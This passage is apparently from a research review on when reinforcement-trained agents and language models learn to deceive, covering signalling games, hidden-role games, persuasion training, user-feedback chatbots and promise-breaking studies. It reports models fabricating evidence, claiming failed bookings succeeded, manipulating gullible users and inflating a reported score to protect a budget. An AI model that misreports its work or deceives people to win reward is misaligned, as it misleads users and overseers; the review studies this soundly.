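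The sender doesn't run out of messages, because it reuses old ones. After abandoning the lowest message, the sender uses it only in occasional random experiments, so the receiver treats it as uninformative and responds with about 0.5, the average state. That response suits the sender in some states near the middle, so it starts using the message there, and the cycle continues. Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an escalator. At the top of the scale, where the sender has no higher state to imitate, it uses the same message for several states, and this part of the code stays stable.

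The messages remain informative despite the constant inflation. In simulations with 21 states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender came close to revealing every state below the stable group, and both players earned more than in the best equilibrium of the original game. The receiver wasn't fooled, because by assumption it always knew the current code, much as the buyers in Kartik's model discount the claims they expect sellers to inflate. A slower receiver would presumably be misled after each change in the code. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that the cycles might then widen, or that communication might collapse into babbling.

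The two studies probably reach different results because they handle exploration and the receiver's adaptation differently. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, the temperature falls towards zero. A message that neither algorithm tries any more keeps its old estimate, so the algorithms miss small gains from changing strategy. A run ends when both strategies have been nearly constant for 10,000 rounds. In Calvano and colleagues' model, some random experimentation never stops, and the receiver adjusts immediately to each change in the sender's strategy, so the sender's estimates are always slightly out of date. The models also have different numbers of states, and neither study isolates which difference matters most.

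Random experimentation can produce exaggeration even when interests coincide. Suppose that b is zero and the sender is honest except for a fifth of its messages, which it picks at random. The receiver allows for this by responding to the message for 0.1 with 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.18, and to the message for 0 with 0.1. In state 0.1, the sender therefore does better by sending the message for 0, which gets both players exactly the action they want.

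This is why perfect honesty did not last in Calvano and colleagues' main simulations without bias. They started 1,000 runs from complete honesty, and in every one the sender ended up using the same message for several extreme states. The players lost little, at most 1.5 per cent of what they could gain from communicating. Reducing exploration much more slowly nearly always restored full honesty. An agent that exaggerates may therefore be compensating for a cautious audience, so exaggeration alone is weak evidence that its interests conflict with the receiver's.

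### Communication and manipulation

Information can also pass between agents when the sender would be better off concealing it. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on a circular version of the game in *Emergent Communication under Competition*. The sender sees its own target, a random point on the circle, and the receiver's target lies b degrees further round. The receiver sees only the sender's message and picks a point. Each player's loss is the angle between that point and its own target, which averages 90 degrees for both players if the message carries no information.

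When the networks chose messages from a fixed vocabulary, they shared less information as b grew. By 120 degrees, communication was erratic and negligible, and at 180 degrees, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, they learned to share nothing useful. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a review of multi-agent learning, argues that situations mixing cooperation and competition are more open to deception than those with only one of the two. Judging by the circle game, one reason may be that the receiver never comes to rely on the messages in pure conflict.

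Noukhovitch and colleagues then let the sender use any number as its message. The combined losses fell, which could be mistaken for better communication. When b was 120 or 150 degrees, the receiver found its own target almost exactly, and the sender's loss was close to b. The sender could have reduced its loss to 90 degrees by sending the same message every time, but it did not learn to do so.

They therefore distinguish communication, which leaves both sides better off than silence, from manipulation, in which one side exploits the other. In these runs the receiver exploited the sender, the reverse of ordinary deception. Information transfer is a poor measure of honesty, since a sender may reveal the truth only because it hasn't learned to hide it. The result depended on the design. Some runs with a fixed vocabulary also produced manipulation, but a different design with numerical messages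 produced communication that benefited both sides.

Senders did learn to conceal information in another of their experiments, a negotiation game first studied by Cao and colleagues. Two agents, A and B, take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items, which they value differently, and A goes first. A took nearly everything when neither agent could see the other's proposals, but the split was close to even when both could. When Noukhovitch and colleagues let each agent choose which parts of its proposals to reveal, A hid everything, while B tried to communicate.

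Revealing a proposal was very easy in this version, so A's silence probably wasn't a failure to learn. Noukhovitch and colleagues also removed A's reason to keep B uninformed by changing the rules so that the game ended only when one agent repeated the other's last proposal. Both agents then did badly without communication, but when they had a channel for free-form messages, they learned to use it and both gained.

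### False messages to a trusting team

In the sender-receiver games, the two sides worked out a code together, so an observer had no independent standard for calling a message false. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, supplied such a standard by first training a cooperative team. In one task, six agents explored a grid, earned a reward for each square no agent had visited, and learned to send messages that encoded what they had observed. The researchers then replaced one of the six with an agent that learned to maximise only its own reward, while the rest of the team kept its old behaviour.

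The new agent's average scores show how much it gained from being able to send messages, and how it fared once the team had trained further in its presence:

| Task | Agent can send messages | Agent can't send messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a grid | 103.7 | 45.5 | 32.9 |
| Explore one side of a divided grid | 90.9 | 27.6 | 10.4 |
| Reach assigned goals without collisions | 37.7 | 17.8 | 5.6 |

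The agent more than doubled its score in every task by sending messages. Its teammates did worse as a result, and in the first task their average score fell from 67.1 to 45.6. Nobody had rewarded the agent for misleading them. Blumenkamp and Prorok point out that it was only programmed to disregard the other agents' rewards.

To find out what the messages meant, the researchers trained another network on the cooperative team's messages to reconstruct an agent's observations. Its reconstructions matched what the cooperative agents had seen, but not what the self-interested agent had seen. The self-interested agent's messages also distorted its teammates' estimates of which squares the team had covered. This is strong evidence that the messages worked as false reports, whereas the mismatch alone could mean that the agent had developed a private code.

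Retraining the team removed the advantage. The team's average score in the first task recovered to 60.8, and the self-interested agent scored less than when it couldn't send messages, although its scores in the third task varied too widely to draw much from the difference. The self-interested agent did not keep learning while the team adapted, so it had no chance to develop a new deception. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where both sides keep learning to future work. In another test, they physically separated the agents to stop them competing for the same squares, and being able to send messages then made no difference to performance.

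The training method also made deception unusually easy to discover. The teammates already relied on messages, so a false one could influence them immediately. The learning rule used the effects of the agent's messages on the probability of each teammate's actions to adjust those messages towards a higher reward for the agent. An agent that learned by trial and error alone would have had to discover these effects by chance.

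### The team that didn't learn to deceive

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) tested agents in a game where disguise looks useful. Four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier must find the general and shoot him. A neutral green player earns points by harvesting trees. Only the red player can see the others' roles. The players can't talk, so the blue and green players have to judge roles from movements and shots.

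Red appears to have a reason to pass for somebody else, since a blue player who identifies it can shoot it. Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents on the game's rewards alone. In another four sets, they also rewarded red for misleading actions. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) calls the second approach deceptive reinforcement learning, because it makes deception part of the training objective, and distinguishes it from deception that emerges without explicit reward.

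The bonus depends on what an action would reveal to an observer:

bonus = −log ρ, where ρ = (probability of the action given the agent's true role) / (probability of the action given what the observer believes)

Suppose an observer thinks a player has a 20 per cent chance of being red. A red player would walk towards the general with probability 0.6, and any other player with probability 0.1. The observer therefore expects this action with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.2, so ρ is 0.6 / 0.2, or 3. The action would raise the observer's suspicion from 20 to 60 per cent, and red's bonus is about −1.1. If red instead takes an action that red players take with probability 0.05 and others with probability 0.3, ρ is 0.2, suspicion drops to 4 per cent and the bonus is about 1.6. The agent has to estimate these quantities, so during training it learns to predict what the others would infer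 about it.

The bonus worked as intended. Blue players gave an average probability of 0.62 to other players' true roles when red had trained with the bonus, compared with 0.71 when red had trained without it. Blue players would have scored 0.66 by ignoring all behaviour and going only by the size of each team, so red's disguise left them worse informed than if they had observed nothing.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, even after 300 million interactions per run. Blue acted honestly in both conditions, as expected, because blue players had to recognise each other to move the general. Surprisingly, green began honestly and then behaved more and more deceptively, although it had no bonus and no stake in the general's fate. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red's imitation of green made blue hostile to anyone who looked green, so green had to look like something else to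 survive. This explanation fits the runs in which red trained with the bonus better than the runs in which red did not disguise itself.

They suggest that red failed to deceive without a bonus either because deception was less valuable than they expected or because effective deception was hard to learn. Red's scores give some support to both explanations. On a scale from −10 for a defeat to 10 for a victory, red averaged −8.71 without the bonus and −7.21 with it. The improvement was small and appeared only at the end of training, so disguise was far from a winning strategy. But the game's own score did improve, which means that red had missed a better way to play under ordinary training. With only four runs in each condition, the size of the gain is uncertain, and the bonus may have helped partly by giving red more frequent feedback.

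A learner can miss a gain like this because it reinforces only what it has already tried. Suppose a disguise helps only after ten unusual moves in a row, and the agent tries each with probability 1/10. It would complete the sequence by chance once in ten billion attempts. If it gives up after five moves, it has wasted time it could have spent searching for the general, so training may discourage the moves that would eventually have helped. Agents also usually explore less as training goes on, which makes a late discovery less likely.

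Deception also depends on what the audience has learned, because a disguise is useless against players who don't infer roles from behaviour. Blue's 0.71 against undisguised red players was only slightly better than the 0.66 available from counting, so red had few inferences to exploit. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, a review, describes a similar obstacle to the evolution of signals. A signal and the response to it must develop together, and either one alone may be useless or harmful, so selection can easily remove it. The foraging robots overcame this obstacle by accident, because crowds at the food made blue light worth following before any robot used it to mislead.

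An agent may therefore learn to be honest either because deception earns no extra reward or because it never finds a deceptive strategy that would. The red player's bonus helped to separate these possibilities by leading training towards behaviour it would otherwise have missed. Human examples could have a similar effect on a language model, which need not discover bluffing and disguise by chance because its training text contains many descriptions of them.

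## What do language models learn when training rewards persuading an audience?

To test whether a reward leads a language model to deceive, researchers train the model to persuade an audience and compare it with the same model before that training.

Suppose a model writes two pitches for a phone case, a shopper picks one, and the developer trains the model to write more like the chosen pitch. The product description doesn't mention the material, but one pitch says the case is soft silicone, which the shopper can't check. The developer records only the choice, so if invented details help sell phone cases, the model will learn to invent them.

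How quickly this happens depends on how much the audience likes the false version. Let p be the share of pitches that contain a false claim, and w the chance that such a pitch beats one without. If the model writes the two pitches independently, the winner contains a false claim with probability:

p² + 2p(1 − p)w

When w is 50 per cent, the share of false claims among the winners equals p, so false claims become no more common. When p is 1 per cent and w is 60 per cent, that share is about 1.2 per cent. If the model reproduces the winners faithfully and the developer repeats the process, the share reaches about 6 per cent after ten rounds. If the audience could check claims, w would fall below 50 per cent and the same procedure would make false claims rarer.

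### Early negotiators

In an early example, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to negotiate in English (*Deal or No Deal?*). Agents that learned to maximise their own goals did much better than agents that only imitated human negotiators. Some of the goal-maximising agents pretended to want an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later appear to make a concession by giving it up.

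Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, is a more disputed case. Players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so they can break any promise. Cicero's developers said they designed it to be largely honest by training it to write messages that matched its planned moves. Park and colleagues charged that it deceived other players anyway, including by betraying its allies. Cicero could change its plan after sending a message, so a broken promise doesn't prove that the message was false when sent. It also learned to write messages by imitating human players, while reinforcement learning shaped its choice of moves. We can therefore learn little from this case about what models learn when they are rewarded for persuasion.

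### Sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran contests like the one between the two phone-case pitches. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The model was then trained on the message the majority preferred. In a second version, it was also trained to predict the audience's comments.

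To measure deception, El and Zou had GPT-4o compare each message with its source. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged. They also labelled 20 messages in each of these categories by hand, and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 in each.

| Content flagged | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
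| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The trained models beat the untrained ones by modest margins. With this audience, the largest gain was for Qwen's posts, which won 7.5 points more than the 50 per cent expected in an even contest. In 520 of 925 comparisons, real people also chose one trained Llama model's product descriptions over the original model's.

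Some of the large percentage increases reflect small counts. Misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches rose by 57 per cent, which means about 15 flagged pitches out of 1,024 instead of 9. The paper's abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation from a different model, Qwen.

False content didn't always rise with success. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of personal biographies. With this audience, misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 18 per cent on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change.

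Some of the increase may also have had a cause other than a preference for false claims. Choosing the better of two posts can at most double the share that contain a false claim, which would take Qwen from 1.66 to about 3.3 per cent. Qwen reached 3.97 per cent, although this figure varied from 3.2 to 5.0 over three runs of the check. One of the paper's examples suggests another cause. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing. The untrained model's post gave no number, a model trained on winning posts gave the right one, and a model also trained on comments wrote that 80 people had died. Eighty is hardly more persuasive than 78, so the audience may have liked specific details, some of which the models got wrong.

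### Prosecutors and bargainers

The effect was much larger when the reward was the change in a listener's belief. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had two Qwen models play the prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three messages to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. After each message, the juror stated a probability of conviction. The reward was the final probability minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

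The untrained models raised the probability given by a stubborn juror, who started at 10 per cent, by 49 and 37 percentage points. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, both raised it by 86 percentage points. Over the same period, fabricated claims, which had no basis in the list of evidence, rose from about one per game to more than six. The larger Qwen model also counted these claims, so the figures depend on its judgement.

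Prosecutor models trained against a neutral juror, who started at 50 per cent, used false information in 73 per cent of games, while those trained against the stubborn juror did so in nearly all games. A prosecutor could gain up to 90 points with the stubborn juror, compared with 50 with the neutral one. The prosecutors also fabricated more in two tasks they had not trained on, promoting a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

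Wei and colleagues then analysed 8,800 games to see which tactics were associated with larger changes in belief, after adjusting for the case, the model and the prompt. Fabrication and misrepresentation had some of the strongest associations, but logical argument was also associated with larger changes. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, so training could favour whichever was easier to learn.

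A fabricated claim isn't necessarily deceptive, because the model may treat it as true. Wei and colleagues asked models whether claims the models had fabricated were accurate. Models from later in training accepted more of the same false claims than earlier ones did, and all of them made more mistakes during an argument than outside it. A model that mistakes its own fabrication for evidence does not meet Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, although the juror is just as misled. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related change in Llama models, which became more indifferent to the truth after training on human preferences.

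A reward can encourage dishonesty without referring to the listener's beliefs. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its profit when bargaining over cheap groceries. In each round, the buyer and seller both sent a message and a price, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Each side knew the most it would pay or the least it would accept, but in some versions it did not know the other side's limit.

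The opponent was an untrained copy of the model. GPT-5.2 rated how truthfully each side described its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the other side even at its own expense. Training lowered this rating by 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. One trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average by agreeing.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested whether the messages produced these profits by removing them and leaving only the prices. The trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared. The trained seller kept its price advantage, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63 to 2.5 per cent. The buyer's better price therefore depended on what it told the seller. The seller got its higher price by making aggressive offers, but it needed messages to get the buyer to agree.

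### Misleading only the users on whom it works

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train chatbots on user ratings, such as a thumbs up or down. They used language models to play the users and score each reply from 1 to 10. They then repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write more like the top-scoring sixteenth of its conversations and less like the lowest-scoring sixteenth.

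In one task, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight or a restaurant table. The booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give low ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It sometimes also tried to discourage the user from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Before this training, the model had behaved well in nearly all such conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

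This task combines a conflict of interest with an uninformed listener. The rating depends on what the user believes about the booking, and the conversation ends before the user can discover the truth. The incentive would be very different if the user could revise the rating at the airport.

In another task, users described a temptation such as drinking or gambling. Some were gullible and gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged the habit, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged the habit only in them. Much of this was more harmful advice than deception, but it shows how closely training can fit a model's behaviour to its audience. Such targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. The trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests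 for toxicity and sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear.

Williams and colleagues designed the ratings so that harmful replies could score higher, and no real users took part. Their results therefore show what a model can learn from gullible users, but don't measure how common such users are.

### Would any further training have done the same?

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow task, can weaken a model's earlier safety training whatever the reward. El and Zou compared fine-tuned models only with the same models before fine-tuning, so their comparison can't rule this out. A better comparison would be a copy fine-tuned on messages picked at random. Random picking sets w to 1/2 in the formula, so selection would have no effect and any rise in false claims would have to come from the fine-tuning itself.

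Other experiments test the effect of the reward more directly by changing it while keeping the training method the same. Wei and colleagues deducted 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each type of dishonest or coercive tactic it used in a game. This cut the average number of such tactics by 57 per cent in one model and 55 per cent in the other. Without the deduction, the number rose by more than 25 per cent. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced their use at first, but the models soon returned to them when the reward depended only on persuasion.

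Abdulhai and colleagues also compared rewards for the seller in their house-viewing task. They fine-tuned a small Llama model in several ways, including with an algorithm called KTO, which learns from examples of good and bad conversations:

| Training | Task success | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Imitating sample conversations | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| KTO, reward for task success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
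| KTO, reward for low misalignment | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Imitation did not make the seller more misleading. With KTO, how misleading the seller was depended on the reward. But rewarding success did not make the seller more successful, so this experiment can't show whether a seller that learned to persuade would also become more deceptive.

In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned chatbot treated gullible users differently from other users, in line with how each group rated it. This comparison provides another kind of control, because if fine-tuning had simply damaged the chatbot's safety training, it should have given everyone worse advice. The bargaining experiment has a similar contrast. When one Qwen model learned both roles by playing against itself, its honesty rating fell by 0.24 to 0.43 as a seller but by no more than 0.12 as a buyer, and prices also moved in the seller's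 favour.

The results of the best-known experiment with human judges are now in doubt. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict what people will approve of and supplies the reward. People then had three minutes to judge the trained model's answer to a question about a long passage. In one version of the experiment, people accepted 70 per cent of wrong answers after the training, up from 47 per cent before. Training with a reward for correct answers misled people much less, which seemed to show that rewarding approval was the cause.

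But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious bugs in the original paper's code. According to their review, the model couldn't learn to be right, so it would naturally learn to be persuasive. When they repeated the version with the 70 per cent figure, using a newer model and corrected code, training greatly improved the model's accuracy instead of teaching it to mislead. They do not dispute that human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but their result suggests the incentive matters most when a model has no honest way to earn the reward.

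Commercial training also affects deception differently across tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with its instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to be helpful and safe. The tuned model misled house buyers much more (0.67 compared with 0.20) but misled patients less when giving nutrition advice (0.33 compared with 0.52). This fits a greater conflict of interest in the housing task, since the seller wants a viewing whatever the house is like, while the nutritionist wants the patient to be healthy. Abdulhai and colleagues also suggest that the untuned model may have been unable to engage fully with the strategic side of selling houses.

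### Changing what the reward favours

Penalising dishonesty limited how persuasive Wei and colleagues' prosecutors became. With the penalty, the change in the juror's belief grew by about a quarter during training. With a reward for persuasion alone, it grew by three quarters in one model and more than doubled in the other.

The penalty also reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts. This may be partly because the prosecutor lost 0.3 the first time it used false information in a game, but nothing for further fabrications. The first fabrication therefore had to raise the probability of conviction by more than 30 percentage points to be worthwhile. The auditor that imposed the penalty also measured the results, so some of the improvement could reflect tactics that it missed.

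Wei and colleagues added training that made the prosecutor models almost perfect at identifying false claims, but the models used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before. The reward for persuasion had not changed, so the models still had the same incentive to use those tactics.

Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, which also avoided mentioning the error and was harder for the filter to catch.

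## Do language models deceive more as interests diverge and stakes rise?

A payoff described in a prompt doesn't change the model the way a training reward does, so it is less obvious that a larger payoff will produce more deception. Researchers have tested this by varying how far a model's interests diverge from its reader's, how much it would gain by breaking a promise, and how much money a false report would save or win.

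### Advice from a biased model

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the broker's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. The prompt gave each model the payoffs, the true state (between 0 and 1) and the bias b, the amount by which the receiver's action had to exceed the state to maximise the model's payoff. The model then sent one short message. The researchers tested the same 200 states at each of five levels of bias and collected 39,569 messages under several versions of the prompt.

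The researchers used a statistical program as the receiver. They trained it on some of a model's messages paired with their states, then had it estimate the states from the remaining messages. They divided the scale into 20 equal bins and measured how much the estimates reduced uncertainty about which bin the state was in, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
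|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full honesty | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The last column leaves out Llama-3.3-70B because 16.4 per cent of its messages broke the format rules. The other models' messages became less informative as the bias grew, but the models still over-communicated, as people do in laboratory versions of the game. At the largest bias, they revealed about 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows.

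They did this by reporting the true state plus their bias. With a state of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, a typical message would be "0.52". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. A receiver who notices the pattern can subtract the bias and recover the true state.

The models therefore gained nothing by exaggerating. At a bias of 0.12, their median loss was 0.0163, close to the 0.0144 they would have lost by being completely honest and well below the 0.0496 of the two-interval equilibrium.

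The small excess over 0.0144 implies that the receiver's estimates were typically off by about 0.04, whereas the error would be about 0.19 in equilibrium. Each bin is 0.05 wide, so an error of 0.04 often puts an estimate in the wrong bin. The messages had not become vague, so the fall in the information score from 0.996 to 0.815 probably reflects slightly less precise communication.

The program adapted to whatever code a model used, so a model could only lose by being vague. These results therefore don't show that the models would stay informative when vagueness would benefit them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would next test a game in which vagueness benefits the model.

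The results also don't show that the models were honest. The models were not told that the receiver would correct for their bias, and adding b to the state is a sender's best strategy if the receiver takes the number literally. Kartik and colleagues' financial analyst would make the same announcement if every investor were credulous. A trusting user would act on a figure that was 0.12 too high. Telling the models that accurate and honest communication was important made almost no difference.

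People may also be worse than the program at correcting for exaggeration. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites some experiments in which human receivers gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they discounted information too heavily.

### An error in reading the messages

The models might have reported plain numbers because they couldn't work out the equilibrium. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals it had. The researchers at first misread the answers as showing that even capable models could not use the hint.

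The original program took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line relating those numbers to the true states. This worked when nearly every message was a plain number. With the hint, however, a model might write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another. The program read these as 7 and 0.51 and treated both as points on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the exact boundaries of the seven-interval equilibrium in 80 per cent of its messages, but the analysis detected only two intervals and produced an information score of 0.170.

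The corrected program handles each format separately. It replaces a stated interval with its midpoint, still fits a line to plain numbers, and gives each numbered label the average of the states it was used for. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529. The researchers also searched the messages for correct intervals, which requires no fitted program. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four models almost never did.

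This error did not affect the main result, which came from messages without the hint, but the choice of program mattered there too. A program based on sentence embeddings, which represent a text's general meaning, couldn't recover the value of a number such as 0.0592, so it wrongly identified almost complete disclosure as babbling.

Models that state the right intervals may be recalling them rather than working them out, since the formula is probably in their training data. In a further test, the researchers told the models that there were two more intervals than the equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave a correct interval in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages, but no other model did so in more than 2 per cent at any bias. Using the hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, so the models had usually done better by reporting plain numbers.

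### Six games with broken promises

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tested whether nine models kept promises in six games, played in groups of three to five. Each model read the rules, the action it had supposedly announced, and the other players' announcements, then chose what to do. The researchers asked five times in each situation and used the most common answer. On average, the models broke the promise in 56.6 per cent of situations. Qwen3-30B did so least often, at 29.4 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash most often, at 68.2 per cent.

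In the fishing game, three players each catch up to 5 fish from a shared lake. If the total exceeds 9, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Otherwise, each player's payoff is the number of fish it caught. Suppose an agent has announced 2 fish and the other two players have announced 4 each. If they all keep their promises, the total is 10 and the agent gets 0. If it catches only 1, the total is 9 and it gets 1. Catching none also saves the lake but earns the agent nothing, and catching more than 2 still leaves it with nothing. The deception incentive is therefore:

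Γ = 1 − 0 = 1

Breaking this promise also helps the other players, who get 4 fish each instead of nothing.

In the public goods game, a player can betray the others by breaking a promise to contribute. Three players start with 5 tokens each and choose how many to put into a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally. If all three announce 5 and keep their word, each ends up with 7.5. If one instead contributes nothing, it keeps its 5 tokens and receives 5 from the pool, so its deception incentive is 10 − 7.5, or 2.5. The other two end up with 5 each.

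To separate such cases, Shi and colleagues sort broken promises into four classes. For each class, they also calculate an exploitation rate, which is the number of lies the models told divided by the number of situations where such a lie was possible.

| Class | Agent's payoff | Result for the group | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
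| Altruistic | Does not rise | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | No better | 19.3% |

Like the deception incentive, this classification assumes that everybody else keeps their promises. In the volunteer's dilemma, every player loses 5 if nobody volunteers. If somebody does, volunteers get 0 and the others get 1. If two of three players have announced that they will volunteer, either could withdraw and earn 1 instead of 0, and each withdrawal would count as win-win. But if both withdraw, all three lose 5.

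### Counting the opportunities

A game with more chances to profit from lying will produce more lies from the same player. GPT-5 broke 50 per cent of its promises in the three-player diner's dilemma, where diners split a bill equally, and 83 per cent in the three-player public goods game. The rates differ because the public goods game offered more profitable lies, not because GPT-5 was more honest as a diner. An expensive meal always gives a diner a higher payoff than a cheap one, so lying was profitable only when the agent had announced the cheap meal, which was half of the situations. In the public goods game, an agent profits by breaking any promise to contribute, and five of the six possible announcements are such promises. The figures show that in these two games GPT-5 broke every promise it could profit from breaking and kept all the others.

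The size of the profit made no difference to whether GPT-5 broke its promises in the public goods game. It withheld a contribution it had announced even when doing so gained it only half a token, as it did for a contribution of 1 token. Some other models were more restrained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 42 per cent of its promises in the same game, or about half of those it could profit from breaking.

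Exploitation rates were 72.9 per cent for win-win lies and 38.4 per cent for selfish ones. Shi and colleagues interpret this difference as reluctance to harm the group, and the rates do suggest that, but part of the difference may come from games that offer both kinds of lie at once.

In the weakest-link game, for example, a player's payoff is three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. Suppose an agent has announced an effort of 4 and the lowest of the other players' efforts is 1. Keeping the promise earns −5. Dropping to 0 earns 0 but lowers the group's minimum effort, so it counts as selfish. Dropping to 1 earns 1 and harms nobody. An agent that cares only about its own payoff will therefore drop to 1, and the calculation will count this as passing up a selfish lie.

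The diner's dilemma and the public goods game are a cleaner test because every profitable lie in them is selfish. The results for each game imply that the models took about 76 per cent of the opportunities for such lies in the diner's dilemma and 66 per cent in the public goods game. These rates are close to the average for win-win lies, so concern for the group probably restrained the models less than the overall figures suggest.

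A low rate of lying may also reflect poor play. Qwen3-30B never broke a promise in the public goods game. In the weakest-link game, it also kept its promise in about 80 per cent of situations where changing its effort would have benefited it without making the group worse off, so it may have been repeating the number in the prompt rather than acting in good faith.

### Promises that the models did not make

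One objection is that the models never made these promises. The researchers chose the action, wrote in the prompt that the model had "publicly announced" it, and also instructed the model to maximise its final payout. A person in the same position might reasonably feel no obligation to keep the promise.

Shi and colleagues reply that assigned announcements give every model the same opportunities, and that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably also break one it made itself.

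The first part of this reply is a good reason for the design, but the second is less certain. A model that writes its own announcement can announce an action it already intends to take, and then it has no reason to break the promise. In a follow-up, Shi and colleagues let models make their own announcements. Some models treated these as binding and others did not, and the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every promise in another.

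The explanations also suggest that many models ignored their promises. GPT-5.1 rated how much awareness of the broken promise each explanation showed. In 83 per cent of GPT-5-mini's broken promises, the explanation didn't mention the announcement, compared with 26 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. One explanation from GPT-5-nano, which had supposedly announced 1 fish and then caught 5, mentioned only whether the lake would survive. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, so a model may have considered the promise without mentioning it. Still, an agent that just picks the best action given what the others have announced will often break its word without trying to mislead anyone. Its broken promises count as lies under this study's definition, but they may not count as deception under Ward and colleagues' definition, which requires intention.

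### Money to protect and money to win

GPT-5 responded more gradually to incentives in a different experiment, which one researcher ran as a research sprint. GPT-5 played the lead analyst of a company's domestic projects group, which had a budget of $3 million and competed for money with an international group. The analyst had instructions to prioritise US interests, knew that the group's performance score was 71.3 per cent, and had to report the score. Other documents implied that the coming budget decision would favour the group only if the analyst reported at least 90 per cent.

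The researcher varied how much the group stood to lose or gain and collected 50 responses for each amount. The table shows approximately how often GPT-5 inflated the score:

| Amount at stake | To avoid a cut | To win an increase |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 28% | 2% |
| $1.5 million | 40% | 12% |
| $2 million | 44% | 14% |
| $2.5 million | 60% | 20% |
| $3 million | 64% | 20% |

GPT-5 never inflated the score when the budget was going to stay the same, or when it faced the largest cut but had no sign that its report would affect the decision. These results suggest that it lied to influence the budget, and that the threat of a cut alone was not enough to make it lie.

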